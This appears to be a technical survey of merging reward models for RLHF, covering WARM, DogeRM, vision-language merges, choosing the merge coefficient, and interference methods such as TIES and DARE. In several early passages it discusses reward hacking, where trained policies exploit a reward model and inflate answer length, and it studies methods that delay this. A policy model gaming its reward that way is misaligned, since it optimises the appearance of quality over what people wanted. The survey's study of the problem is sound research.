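
Ramé and colleagues used best-of-N experiments to test whether better accuracy leads to better answers. One language model wrote 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and another wrote 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. Different reward models then picked a summary for each post, and a larger reward model not used in the selection scored the picks. A weight average of two models picked better summaries than a score ensemble of the same two, and a weight average of six did better still. The six-model average's picks beat randomly chosen summaries in up to 92.5% of comparisons judged by PaLM-L. No other method won more than half of its comparisons with the six-model average.

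The same experiments show a practical advantage of averaging. When choosing from 1,000 summaries per post, the second most accurate reward model picked better summaries than the most accurate one. Test accuracy is therefore an unreliable way to choose the single best reward model, and averaging several makes the choice less important.

In the best-known result, which used reinforcement learning, a policy trained for 3,500 steps with the six-model average won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. Averaging more models also delayed reward hacking, which appears as a drop in the larger reward model's score as training continues. Averaging ten models delayed it longer than averaging six but did not raise the policy's peak score. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the four extra models were less accurate.

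The 79.4% figure is not a comparison of weight averaging with score ensembling. To limit compute, the experiments included only a two-member ensemble. The two-model average produced a clearly better policy than that ensemble, as scored by the larger reward model, but no experiment compared the six-model average with a six-model ensemble. PaLM-L judged the win-rate comparisons and had also supplied the training labels, so the win rates measure how well a policy matched PaLM-L's preferences. No human readers checked whether the summaries had improved.

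### Later tests of WARM

Two groups have since compared their own methods with WARM, using other models and data. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies from Llama3-8B against an average of six reward models and against three kinds of score ensemble. They compared each policy with one trained using their own method, EPPO, which penalises large changes in the activity of the policy's last layer. The table gives the share of comparisons that EPPO won with GPT-4 as the judge, so a lower figure means the other method did better.

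| Test set | Ensemble: mean score | Ensemble: lowest score | Ensemble: mean with a penalty for disagreement | WARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 64% | 48% | 59% | 56% |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 66% | 63% | 64% | 57% |
| AlpacaFarm | 57% | 45% | 49% | 53% |
| TL;DR summaries | 52% | 56% | 40% | 43% |

EPPO's win rate against WARM was 4 to 9 percentage points lower than its win rate against the plain score ensemble on all four test sets. This supports the claim that averaging weights can be at least as good as averaging scores, although WARM and the plain ensemble were not compared directly. The comparison between WARM and the more cautious ensembles is mixed. Those ensembles treat disagreement between reward models as a sign that a score may be unreliable, which a merged model can't do because it produces only one score.

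Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemma2-2B in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained policies for one pass over the data and compared them with the starting policy, correcting for answer length. The policy trained with a single reward model won 0.1% of comparisons, and its answers more than doubled in length. The policy trained with WARM won 60.7%.

Rescaling a single reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest scores so far, took much less compute and did better, with a win rate of 67.0%. Fu and colleagues' proposed method reached 70.8%. It subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the difference through the logistic function, which also keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Standardising the scores did not prevent the collapse.

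These figures come from the end of training, so they reflect resistance to reward hacking more than the quality of the best policy each method can produce. They still weaken the case for WARM as a defence against reward hacking, since a developer can bound the rewards of one model without training several. But the methods can be combined, because the same transformation works on a merged model's scores. Fu and colleagues did not include a score ensemble, so their experiment doesn't help to show whether averaging weights is better than averaging scores.

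### Averaged reward models in industry

At least two AI companies have averaged reward models in developing major open models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta averaged both reward models and language models from experiments that used different versions of the data or different training settings. Varying the data goes further than WARM. However, the averaged models were probably not domain specialists. About 82% of the human preference comparisons for Llama 3 were general English and 7% were about code, and the report doesn't describe a separate model for each category.

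Google used an improved version of WARM in the reinforcement learning stage of Gemma 3, but the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) does not describe the improvements. The averaged reward models learned from human feedback and were only one source of reward. Google also used feedback from running code and checked answers to mathematics problems against known solutions. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach to post-training but does not mention WARM, so it is unclear whether Google still averages its reward models.

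The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Gemma developers combined scores from several reward models during reinforcement learning for TranslateGemma, a family of translation models. One was a Gemma 3 model trained on ratings of translation errors, another judged how natural the text sounded, and a third was a general reward model adapted from Gemma 3's training. Some scored individual stretches of text, while an ordinary reward model gives one score to a whole answer. The example shows a practical advantage of score ensembles, which can combine models with different designs and pretraining. It does not show that the developers tried merging and rejected it, since averaging the weights of models with such different outputs would make little sense.

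### What changes when the models are specialists

WARM's reward models shared their training data, so a feature that only one of them had learned was likely to be noise, and suppressing it helped. With specialists from different domains, such features may be the reason for merging. For example, a medical specialist may be the only one of four models that has learned to check a drug dose.

The algebra of the toy model is the same in both cases. If one of k specialists has learned a feature, m/M is 1/k, so the feature has an influence of 1/k in a score ensemble and 1/k² in a merged model. With four specialists, these influences are 1/4 and 1/16. This is an inference from the toy model, and Ramé and colleagues do not report it as a result.

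The loss matters because features that all the specialists share keep their full influence. Suppose all four specialists reward clear writing, but only the medical one rewards a correct dose. Answer A is clearer, which is worth 0.2 points, but answer B has the correct dose, which is worth 1 point to the medical specialist. The medical specialist therefore scores B higher by 0.8. The ensemble also scores B higher, but only by 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. The merged model scores A higher, because the correct dose now adds only 0.0625 points.

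Multiplying all four specialists' weights by a larger merge coefficient would not help in the toy model, since it increases the influence of clarity and dose by the same factor. Giving the medical specialist half the total weight would restore the right answer, with 0.25 for the dose against 0.2 for clarity. But the other three specialists would share the remaining half, and their own rare features would lose influence.

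Ramé and colleagues suggest extending WARM to reward models trained on different datasets, such as data from different groups of labellers, and expect the added diversity to help. They also suggest that averaging could protect privacy, because the merged model would memorise less of any one party's preferences. These goals conflict, because averaging that hides details specific to one hospital's data, for example, may also remove expertise that only its specialists had.

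Real reward adapters differ from the toy model in ways that mostly weaken this conclusion. The most important difference is that an adapter rarely creates a feature from nothing. A large language model already knows something about drug doses, and the medical adapter may only make the reward depend on that knowledge more. Suppose the general model has the feature at half strength in both layers, the medical specialist has it at full strength, and the other three specialists leave it unchanged. The feature's influence is then 0.25 in the general model and 1 in the medical specialist. It is 0.44 in the ensemble and 0.39 in the merged model, where each layer has a strength of 0.625. The ensemble therefore keeps 25% of the increase and the merged model keeps 19%. If the general model had lacked the feature entirely, the ensemble would still keep 25%, but the merged model would keep only 6%. This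 agrees with the Taylor expansion, in which the two methods are nearly equivalent when the changes to a shared model are small.

A shared scoring head can also help. If the head is frozen and already gives the feature its full weight, averaging weakens the feature only once, so its influence is 1/k, as in the ensemble. The benefit is less certain in a real network because LoRA usually changes many successive layers. A skill that depends on coordinated changes in several layers could weaken at each one, as the pᴸ result for deeper networks implies.

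If the specialists' features are not separate, the merged model could do better or worse than the 1/k² rule predicts. If medical and legal specialists both learned to penalise unsupported claims, their updates may reinforce each other, and the feature would no longer be rare. If the coding specialist changed the weights that the medical specialist uses to check doses, the merged model could do worse. The independence assumption also fails, because a specialist's training data largely determine what it learns, so m/M is better read as the share of specialists that have a skill than as an estimate of a probability.

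Comparing a merged model with a score ensemble of the same specialists would show how much these departures matter. Each specialist should have the same mixing weight in both, and the reward scales need to match. If both lose a similar amount of accuracy on medical pairs, the main cause is dilution, because the three specialists without medical training outweigh the fourth. A router that picks the medical specialist could avoid that loss. If the merged model does much worse than the ensemble, the additional loss comes from averaging the model weights.

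## Interpolating between a general reward model and a domain model

With weight averaging, a developer can merge a reward model with a language model trained only to generate text, whereas a score ensemble requires every model to output scores. This is useful because language models tuned on mathematics, code or medicine are easy to find, while preference pairs in those fields are scarce.

### How DogeRM combines the two models

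Lin and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 with DogeRM, short for "domain knowledge merged reward model". Their general reward model was LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with answers and then on UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts with preferences from GPT-4. The domain models, or donors, were also based on LLaMA-2-7B and were full models rather than LoRA adapters. Two were published mathematics models, MetaMath and MAmmoTH, and the researchers trained a third on about 185,000 coding examples.

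The merge treats three parts of the models differently:

- **Transformer layers.** The merged weights are λ times the donor's plus 1 − λ times the reward model's.
- **Token embeddings**, the vectors that represent words and word fragments. Tokens in both vocabularies get the same weighted average, and a token that only one model has keeps its vector.
- **Output layers.** The merged model keeps the reward model's scoring head and drops the donor's last layer, which predicts the next token.

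The main experiments used λ = 0.35, which keeps 65% of the reward model's changes and adds 35% of the donor's.

The scoring head was trained on the reward model's features, not the donor's, so it can only work if the merged features stay close to the ones it was trained on. At λ = 1, the layers below the head would come entirely from the donor language model and retain no reward training. Lin and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found that accuracy fell at high values. They recommend staying between 0.2 and 0.5.

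### Gains in mathematics and code

The main test was RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Each RewardBench item is a pair of answers, so guessing gives 50%. The last column of the table gives best-of-16 accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is the share of problems for which the reward model picked a correct answer out of 16 written by LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

| Model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Code | Mathematics | GSM8K, best of 16 |
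|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 68.2 | 35.3 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 85.7 | 79.6 | 40.7 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 40.5 |
| Merged with the code model | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 84.3 | 71.8 | – |
| Merged with MAmmoTH and the code model | – | – | – | 83.0 | 85.2 | 39.5 |

The two mathematics donors raised mathematics accuracy by 11 and 17 points without new preference labels. All three donors raised code accuracy by between 5 and 7 points. The largest code gain on RewardBench came from MetaMath, a mathematics model, although Lin and colleagues conclude that each kind of donor helps most in its own domain. The code donor did best on the code pairs of a second benchmark, Auto-J Eval, scoring 82.1% against 79.8% for either mathematics donor. Part of the improvement therefore seems to be a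 general gain in following technical reasoning rather than knowledge of one subject.

In one of the corrected pairs, the task was to count how many times a bucket must be lowered to empty several wells. Only the merged model preferred the correct program, which rounds each well's count up, to the one that rounds it down. The merge also introduced four new errors in the code set. In one, the merged model preferred a function for differentiating polynomials that does not drop the constant term.

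The method also worked with a second family of models. Merging a reward model based on Mistral-7B with MAmmoTH2-Plus raised its RewardBench mathematics score from 55.0 to 85.0, the largest gain in the study. Its code score fell slightly, from 93.5 to 92.6. In best-of-16 sampling on GSM8K, however, accuracy rose only from 44.2% to 46.6%.

A 30-point gain on the benchmark thus became a gain of 2.4 points in use. One likely reason is how RewardBench builds its mathematics pairs. The preferred answer is a reference solution and the rejected one is a wrong solution by GPT-4, so the two differ in style as well as correctness. A donor trained on worked solutions could change which style the reward model favours and raise its score without making it better at finding mistakes. Best-of-16 sampling lacks this difference in style because one model writes all the candidates. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025)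 rejects RewardBench as a test of recent reward models because its data contains artefacts and the best models already exceed 95%. DogeRM's starting models scored far lower, and the Mistral code result suggests that a donor adds little where the reward model is already strong.

Best-of-16 accuracy on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, was 17.2% both before and after merging with the code model. Lin and colleagues point out that even a perfect choice among the 16 programs would not have scored much higher. They had sampled the programs at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model write nearly the same program every time, so this test is weak evidence about the effect of the merge.

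The last row of the table adds a second donor, with weights of 0.2 for MAmmoTH, 0.2 for the code model and 0.6 for the reward model. This three-way merge matched the MAmmoTH merge in mathematics and came within about a point of the code merge in code. Mathematics and code are closely related, though, and Lin and colleagues leave merging unrelated domains to future work.

### Losses outside the donor's domain

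Lin and colleagues write that their merges cause "no significant degradation in other domains". The ordinary chat scores support this, but all three donors lowered the other two scores, Chat-Hard by 2.0 to 3.1 points and Safety by 0.7 to 1.1 points. They describe both as drops in their appendix. Chat-Hard consists of response pairs that are similar in quality or designed to fool language-model judges. Safety tests whether a reward model prefers refusals of dangerous requests and answers to harmless ones.

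The drops are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. A single merge losing one point on Safety could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for drops across all three merges, although they share a reward model and a test set and so are not independent evidence. The Mistral merge also lost accuracy on Safety but gained on Chat-Hard, so the evidence of a loss is stronger for Safety. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing safety data from a reward model's training improved its reasoning, and suggest that safety and reasoning may conflict. A simpler explanation is that the merge removes 35% of the reward training and a mathematics donor adds nothing to replace it in these categories.

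The starting scores are a bigger problem for the claim. The general reward model scored 47.6% on Chat-Hard and 44.6% on Safety, both worse than guessing, so it had little skill to lose in either category. The results therefore leave open whether interpolation would damage a reward model that is good at safety judgements, which is the case a developer would care about.

Merging also changed the size of the scores. As λ rose, the average margin between the scores of the better and worse programs shrank steadily, even where accuracy improved. In mathematics the margin first grew and then shrank. The size of the margin doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, but in reinforcement learning a smaller margin weakens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so the developer would have to rescale the scores or retune the penalty. Lin and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning,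 because it is sensitive to its settings and their computing budget was small. Their accuracy gains can't substitute for that test, because Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores only loosely predict the quality of trained policies.

### Merging a text reward model into a vision-language model

The donor can also add the ability to handle a new kind of input. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combined text reward models with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which answers questions about images, to build a reward model that can judge such answers without any training on preferences about images.

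The vision model consists of a Llama 3.1 language model, an image encoder and extra layers that pass image features to the language model. Its developers froze the language model while training the extra layers. Most of the visual ability is therefore in parts that a text reward model does not have, and the merge can copy these parts unchanged. Only the transformer layers and token embeddings that both models share need combining. The scoring head comes from the reward model.

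Li and colleagues used two reward models, Tulu-2.5-RM and Tulu-3-RM, both derived from Llama-3.1-8B. They compared plain interpolation with task arithmetic, which gave both task vectors the same coefficient λ, and with the pruning methods TIES and DARE. VL-RewardBench, the main test, has 1,250 pairs of answers to questions about images. For best-of-8 sampling, the vision model generated eight short answers to each question in TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs.

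| Method | VL-RewardBench, Tulu-2.5 | VL-RewardBench, Tulu-3 | TextVQA, Tulu-2.5 | TextVQA, Tulu-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| Vision model as judge | 42.9 | 42.9 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9 | 43.0 | 42.6 | 27.4 |
| Text reward model with image descriptions | 43.8 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 38.3 |
| Interpolation | 51.0 | 51.5 | 54.7 | 45.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9 | 63.7 | 59.0 | 36.0 |
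| TIES | 56.2 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 28.3 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 36.1 |
| DARE with TIES | 57.4 | 63.2 | 57.3 | 56.9 |

On VL-RewardBench, the models being merged scored below chance. Every merge beat both of the models it combined, but plain interpolation only reached chance level. Task arithmetic did much better with the same models. It can add both task vectors at full strength, and Li and colleagues' search selected λ = 1 for both reward models. The best merge scored 66.0%, about the same as GPT-4o's 65.8%.

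The merged models used the images. Without images, the task arithmetic merge with Tulu-2.5-RM fell from 57.9% to 44.9% on VL-RewardBench and from 59.0% to 38.7% on TextVQA. The largest differences were in pairs that test for hallucination, where the model has to detect that an answer describes something not in the image.

Relying on one benchmark would give a misleading picture of the Tulu-3 merges. TIES had the best VL-RewardBench score in the study, but it chose correctly on TextVQA only 28.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% for random choice. Four of the five Tulu-3 merges did worse than random choice on TextVQA. Tulu-3-RM scored only 27.4% by itself, and most of the merges inherited this weakness. Tulu-3-RM may have learned to favour full explanations, which does not help when every candidate is a single word or phrase.

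On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions from academic subjects, the Tulu-2.5 merges scored 27.8% to 31.6% in the standard version, close to the 29.2% for random choice. In a version that puts the whole question inside an image, they scored about 22%, against 18.4% for random choice. The text reward model did slightly better, at 23.4%, when given a written description of the image. Li and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning either.

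*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a clear failure of interpolation. Fine-tuning a vision-language model to score generated images had weakened its general understanding of pictures, and the researchers tried to restore this by interpolating back towards the original model. Preference accuracy stayed above the straight line between the two models' scores, as linear mode connectivity predicts, but it was highest with no merging. Visual understanding fell below the corresponding line and was especially poor when the mixture contained only a little of the reward model.

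The second parent in that experiment was the reward model's own starting point, so the merge was θ₀ + λτ_RM. This scales down the weight change from reward training but adds no new task vector, unlike a merge with a mathematics donor. The result also shows that linear mode connectivity can hold for one skill and fail for another on the same line between two models.

### Choosing λ on a validation set

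The best λ depends on the models and the task, so finding it requires testing different values on labelled pairs. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested encoders that score answer options. The model halfway between the general model and a specialist kept 75% to 83% of the specialist's gain for three specialists, but only 33% for a fourth. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025), a study of merged text generators, lists predicting the best weight without a search as an open question.

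A developer who has domain pairs for the search could also train on them. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their general reward model on the Auto-J Eval pairs. Accuracy on the code pairs used for training rose from 76.2% to 89.3%, but RewardBench code accuracy stayed at 78.8%. Training on the mathematics pairs left RewardBench mathematics accuracy at 68.7% and best-of-16 accuracy on GSM8K at 35.2%, both almost unchanged. Using the pairs to choose λ gave better results, since a search over one number can hardly overfit and the domain knowledge comes from the donor's much larger training set. The comparison slightly favours merging, because the fine-tuning was a single pass at a very low learning rate.

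Choosing λ still requires enough pairs to tell the candidates apart. For n pairs and a true accuracy p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). Li and colleagues chose their coefficients on 400 pairs from RLAIF-V, a set of preferences about image descriptions, and their merges scored between 46.5% and 58.0% on it. At 50% accuracy, 400 pairs give a standard error of 2.5 points. If eleven models guessed independently, the best would score about 54% on average, so much of the variation in the search could be noise.

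In the search for λ, task arithmetic with Tulu-2.5-RM scored 55.3% on the validation set at both λ = 1 and λ = 0, even though at λ = 0 the transformer layers are those of the pretrained model, with no reward training. Another 100 pairs broke the tie in favour of λ = 1. That setting worked well on VL-RewardBench, but the validation set had given little reason to choose it. Li and colleagues also found that the best settings differed between benchmarks, and they call for better validation sets.

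Comparing two merges on the same pairs is more precise than comparing separate accuracies. The standard error of the difference is at most √(q/n), where n is the number of pairs and q is the share on which one merge is right and the other wrong. If q is 20%, the standard error is at most about 2.2 points with 400 pairs and 1 point with 2,000. A few hundred pairs could detect DogeRM's gains of 11 to 17 points on mathematics, but not its one-point losses on Safety. Because general preference pairs are plentiful, a developer could use the scarce domain pairs to look for the large gain and several thousand general pairs to look for small losses, then pick the λ with the highest domain accuracy among those that keep general accuracy within a fixed tolerance.

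Setting λ separately for each question would avoid compromising on one value for all of them, but the labels needed to learn it are even noisier. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which is about text generators, considers training a small model to predict the best λ for each question. The training target is the lowest λ that reaches the highest accuracy over several sampled answers, and with few samples it depends partly on chance. Changing the weights for every question would also give up the main convenience of merging, which is having a single fixed model.

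### Why domain knowledge can improve judgement

A mathematics donor makes a reward model better at choosing between answers even though the donor was not trained on preference pairs. This is probably because the reward model needs both to recognise whether an answer is correct and to give correct answers a higher score. Training on UltraFeedback already teaches it to prefer correct answers, and that preference applies to any subject. The general reward model lacks the ability to spot a mistake in a calculation, which the donor can supply.

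Suppose a reward model scores a solution as 2c + s, where c is its estimated probability that the answer is correct and s is a bonus for polished writing. A correct but plain solution has s = 0, and a wrong but polished one has s = 0.3. A general reward model that is weak at algebra estimates c at 0.55 for the correct solution and 0.45 for the wrong one, so the wrong solution scores higher, at 1.2 against 1.1. If merging with a domain model improves the estimates to 0.75 and 0.25, the correct solution scores higher, at 1.5 against 0.8, even though the weight on correctness is still 2.

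This only works if the donor's knowledge reaches the scoring head in a form it can use. That is plausible when both parents come from the same pretrained model, because they have modified the same features instead of learning separate ones. Lin and colleagues didn't examine the features, so this explanation fits their results but is untested.

It also implies where the method should fail. Suppose a hospital wants answers to patients to leave out exact doses and refer them to a pharmacist, while ordinary labellers prefer complete answers. Two answers can both be medically correct and differ only in this respect. Better estimates of c don't help, because c is the same for both. The merged model would have to penalise completeness instead of rewarding it, and merging in a language model tuned on medical textbooks gives no reason to expect that change. If the donor encodes more information about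 doses, the merged model might even score the complete answer further above the other.

Law and finance have similar rules about what a professional may say and how certain to sound. A donor tuned on real letters from lawyers would at least have learned how lawyers write, but this tuning would not have taught the scoring head to reward that writing. Testing the merged model on pairs of factually correct answers that differ only in how well they meet the profession's standards would show whether it rewards them. Mathematics and code can't provide this test, because the quality of an answer in those fields depends mostly on whether it is correct.

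### Other languages and professional fields

Language is a good test of whether knowledge and preference can be separated, since a model fluent in one language can be merged with a reward model trained on preferences in another. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) gives some reason to expect this to work, although it did not test merging. Reward models trained on English preferences generally beat those trained on target-language preferences when both were tested in the target language. But the test was a translation of RewardBench, so the standard for a good answer was the same in every language.

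Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Guard Vector*, carried out such a merge with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. It writes a verdict of safe or unsafe on each answer, so it is closer to a judge than to a reward model. The researchers added its task vector, at full strength, to versions of the same base model, Llama 3.1, that had been trained further on Korean, Chinese or Japanese, and used no safety labels in those languages. The F₁ score, which is lowered by both missed unsafe answers and false alarms, rose from 82.1 for Llama Guard 3 to 91.6 for the merged model on one Korean test set, and from 83.3 to 94.8 on another.

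The gain depended heavily on the language model. With a different Korean version of Llama 3.1, the score on the second test set was 87.4 instead of 94.8. The merged classifier also wrongly flagged 4.6% of answers in a Korean set containing only safe answers, compared with 0.9% for Llama Guard 3. These errors would be hard to see in a test made up mostly of unsafe answers.

Japanese improved from 73.4 to 80.7, but Chinese only from 43.5 to 48.1, which is too low to be useful. This failure would be expected if the Chinese benchmark's labels follow national content rules that Llama Guard's English training data did not cover, because the standards would then differ as well as the language. The experiment does not separate this explanation from others, such as a weaker Chinese model. *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (2024) merged judges for six languages and found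 that separate judges were still better in the languages with little data.

Nobody appears to have published a reward model merged in this way in medicine, law or finance. The closest work merges models that write text. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) interpolated between a clinical model, which was poor at following instructions, and the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It used SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The merged model 40% of the way towards the general model averaged 70.4% on medical tests, slightly above the clinical model's 69.0%, and the merged models also followed instructions better. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) merged each of five medical expert models with its base model in proportions of 10%, 25% or 50%, chosen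 using validation sets. In finance, *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (Ueda, Portet and colleagues) combined expert models in finance, mathematics and Japanese.

These studies show that a model can retain medical knowledge after interpolation, but they don't show that a scoring head could use it. There is room for a specialised medical judge, as *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports that 43 of 49 studies that used language models as judges in healthcare relied on judges with no medical specialisation.

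For images, developers have mostly trained reward models instead of merging them. *MSRL* (2026) describes a judge that learns first from plentiful text preferences, then from image captions and finally from the few available preferences about images. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains only a linear scoring head on a frozen vision-language model, to score a web caption above an altered copy of it. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this method beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, a larger lead than any of the 2025 merges had. It used about a thousandth of the compute of fine-tuning, and needed human preference labels only to choose which layer the head should use.

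*BaseReward* (2025) reports that adding text preferences improves a reward model for images, but that adding image preferences did not improve results on text-only benchmarks. Reward models built on text-only language models were better at judging text, and the paper suggests choosing between a text reward model and a multimodal one according to the input.

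## Interference between merged adapters and the methods for reducing it

Merging a single donor into a reward model somewhat reduced its accuracy outside the donor's domain. When several adapters are merged, each can also damage what the others learned. Researchers have proposed many methods for reducing this interference, but have tested them mostly on classification and text-generation adapters rather than reward adapters.

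### How to measure interference

Suppose a developer merges a medical adapter, with task vector τ₁, and a coding adapter, with task vector τ₂, and scales both by λ. On medical pairs, the merged model's loss of accuracy relative to the medical specialist is the sum of two parts:

dilution = Acc(θ₀ + τ₁) − Acc(θ₀ + λτ₁)

effect of the coding adapter = Acc(θ₀ + λτ₁) − Acc(θ₀ + λτ₁ + λτ₂)

If the medical adapter scores 80% on medical pairs at full strength and 76% at half strength, and the merged model scores 73%, then dilution accounts for 4 of the 7 lost points and the coding adapter's weights for the other 3. The coding adapter can instead improve the score on medical pairs, in which case its contribution to the loss is negative. Raising λ usually reduces dilution but strengthens the coding adapter's effect. Most published results give only the total loss, so readers can't tell which part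 a remedy has reduced.

### Where interference comes from

The simplest source of interference is sign disagreement. If one adapter raises a weight by 0.06 and another lowers it by 0.05, their sum is 0.01, so the two changes nearly cancel. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) counted such conflicts among eleven task vectors after keeping only the largest 20% of entries in each. Conflicts appeared with only two models, and even between models trained on the same task, and they became more common with more models.

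Dilution needs no disagreement. If one adapter raises a weight by 0.06 and three others leave it unchanged, the average change is only 0.015.

Adapters can also interfere without changing any of the same weights. Suppose a layer has two input features and two output features. The medical adapter adds [[1, 0], [0, 0]] to the weight matrix and the coding adapter adds [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. The two updates have no nonzero entry in common, but their low-rank subspaces overlap because both write to the first output feature. For an input of (1, −1), the medical update adds 1 to that feature and the coding update subtracts 1, so they cancel and the medical signal is lost.

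The last source is an adapter that responds to inputs from another adapter's domain. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, write the merged layer's output for a medical input h₁ as

(W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)h₁ = (W₀ + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁

The first term on the right is the medical specialist's output, and the second is an unwanted shift caused by the coding adapter. If A₂ is the row (0.6, 0.8), B₂ is the column (0, 1) and h₁ is (1, 0), the shift is (0, 0.6), even though the input has nothing to do with code. The coding adapter's training did not penalise this shift, because its data contained no medical inputs. A method that uses only the weights can't detect the shift either, since its size depends on h₁.

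Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO*, measured how much damage remains when merging does not dilute the updates. They made two copies of a trained adapter and added one rank to each, training one new rank on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and the other on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases. Keeping both ranks side by side, which adds both updates at full strength, lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 81.4% on MNLI and from 87.3% to 81.3% on MRPC. Averaging the two ranks into one lowered it to 46.2% and 64.8%, but averaging the factors also shrinks the updates and adds cross terms.

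Low-rank adapters seem to be harder to merge than fully fine-tuned models, and researchers disagree about why. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) attributes the difficulty to overlap. LoRA restricts each task to a few directions, so different tasks compete for the same dominant directions of the pretrained model, and errors in early layers carry through to later ones. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) instead attributes it to a lack of common structure. Given the same inputs, the updates of different LoRA image models produced features that were much less similar to one another than those produced by the updates of fully fine-tuned models.

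Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026) found in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* that the directions in a set of adapters were mostly independent. Together, the adapters spanned about 70% of the total number of dimensions they spanned separately. Both explanations could be partly right if adapters share a few strong directions and differ in the rest. The disagreement matters in practice because some methods are meant to align the adapters and others to keep them apart.

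### TIES

TIES, the method of Yadav and colleagues, deals with sign conflicts and dilution in three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the entries with the largest absolute values, by default the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** At each weight, add up the remaining entries from all the task vectors and take the sign of the total.
3. **Merge.** At each weight, average only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign. Multiply the resulting vector by λ and add it to the base model.

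Trimming is possible because most changes from fine-tuning are unimportant. In the eleven models Yadav and colleagues examined, keeping the top 20% of each task vector preserved nearly all performance. In the invented example below, each adapter changes four weights, and trimming keeps the two largest changes.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical adapter | +0.08 | −0.06 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
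| Coding adapter | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| Legal adapter | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Plain average | +0.023 | −0.020 | +0.033 | +0.017 |
| TIES with λ = 1 | +0.06 | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.05 |

At weight 1, all three entries survive trimming and add up to +0.07, so the elected sign is positive. TIES discards the coding adapter's −0.05 and averages the remaining +0.08 and +0.04. Only one entry survives at each of the other weights, and it keeps its full size. TIES therefore avoids dilution where only one adapter's change survives trimming, but it discards an adapter's entire change to a weight when that change has the opposite sign to the elected one.

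TIES merges adapters that have already been trained, and it needs labelled examples only if the developer wants to tune λ. Yadav and colleagues tested it on (IA)³ adapters, which rescale a model's activations instead of adding low-rank updates. The separate adapters averaged 71.4%, compared with 66.4% for a TIES merge and 63.9% for a merge by task arithmetic.

Results on LoRA adapters are much less consistent. Zhang and Zhou merged eight adapters for language-understanding tasks. TIES scored higher than task arithmetic on Llama-3.2-1B (77.9 vs. 65.7) but lower on Llama-3-8B (53.0 vs. 63.3) and on the text encoder RoBERTa-large (61.3 vs. 70.0). They used fixed coefficients, 0.3 for task arithmetic and 1 for TIES, so tuning them might have changed which method scored higher.

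One possible reason for the poor results is that the entries of a low-rank update depend on one another. The matrix [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 0.25]] has rank 1. Trimming its smallest entry gives [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 0]], which has rank 2 and produces nonzero outputs for inputs that the original maps to zero, such as (1, −2). A trimmed update also no longer fits in an adapter of the original rank, so the developer has to add it to the base weights or compress it.

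### DARE

DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), drops entries at random instead of by size. It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, the medical vector (0.08, −0.06, 0.01, 0.02) might become (0.16, 0, 0.02, 0). Each draw distorts the vector, but the average over many draws approaches the original.

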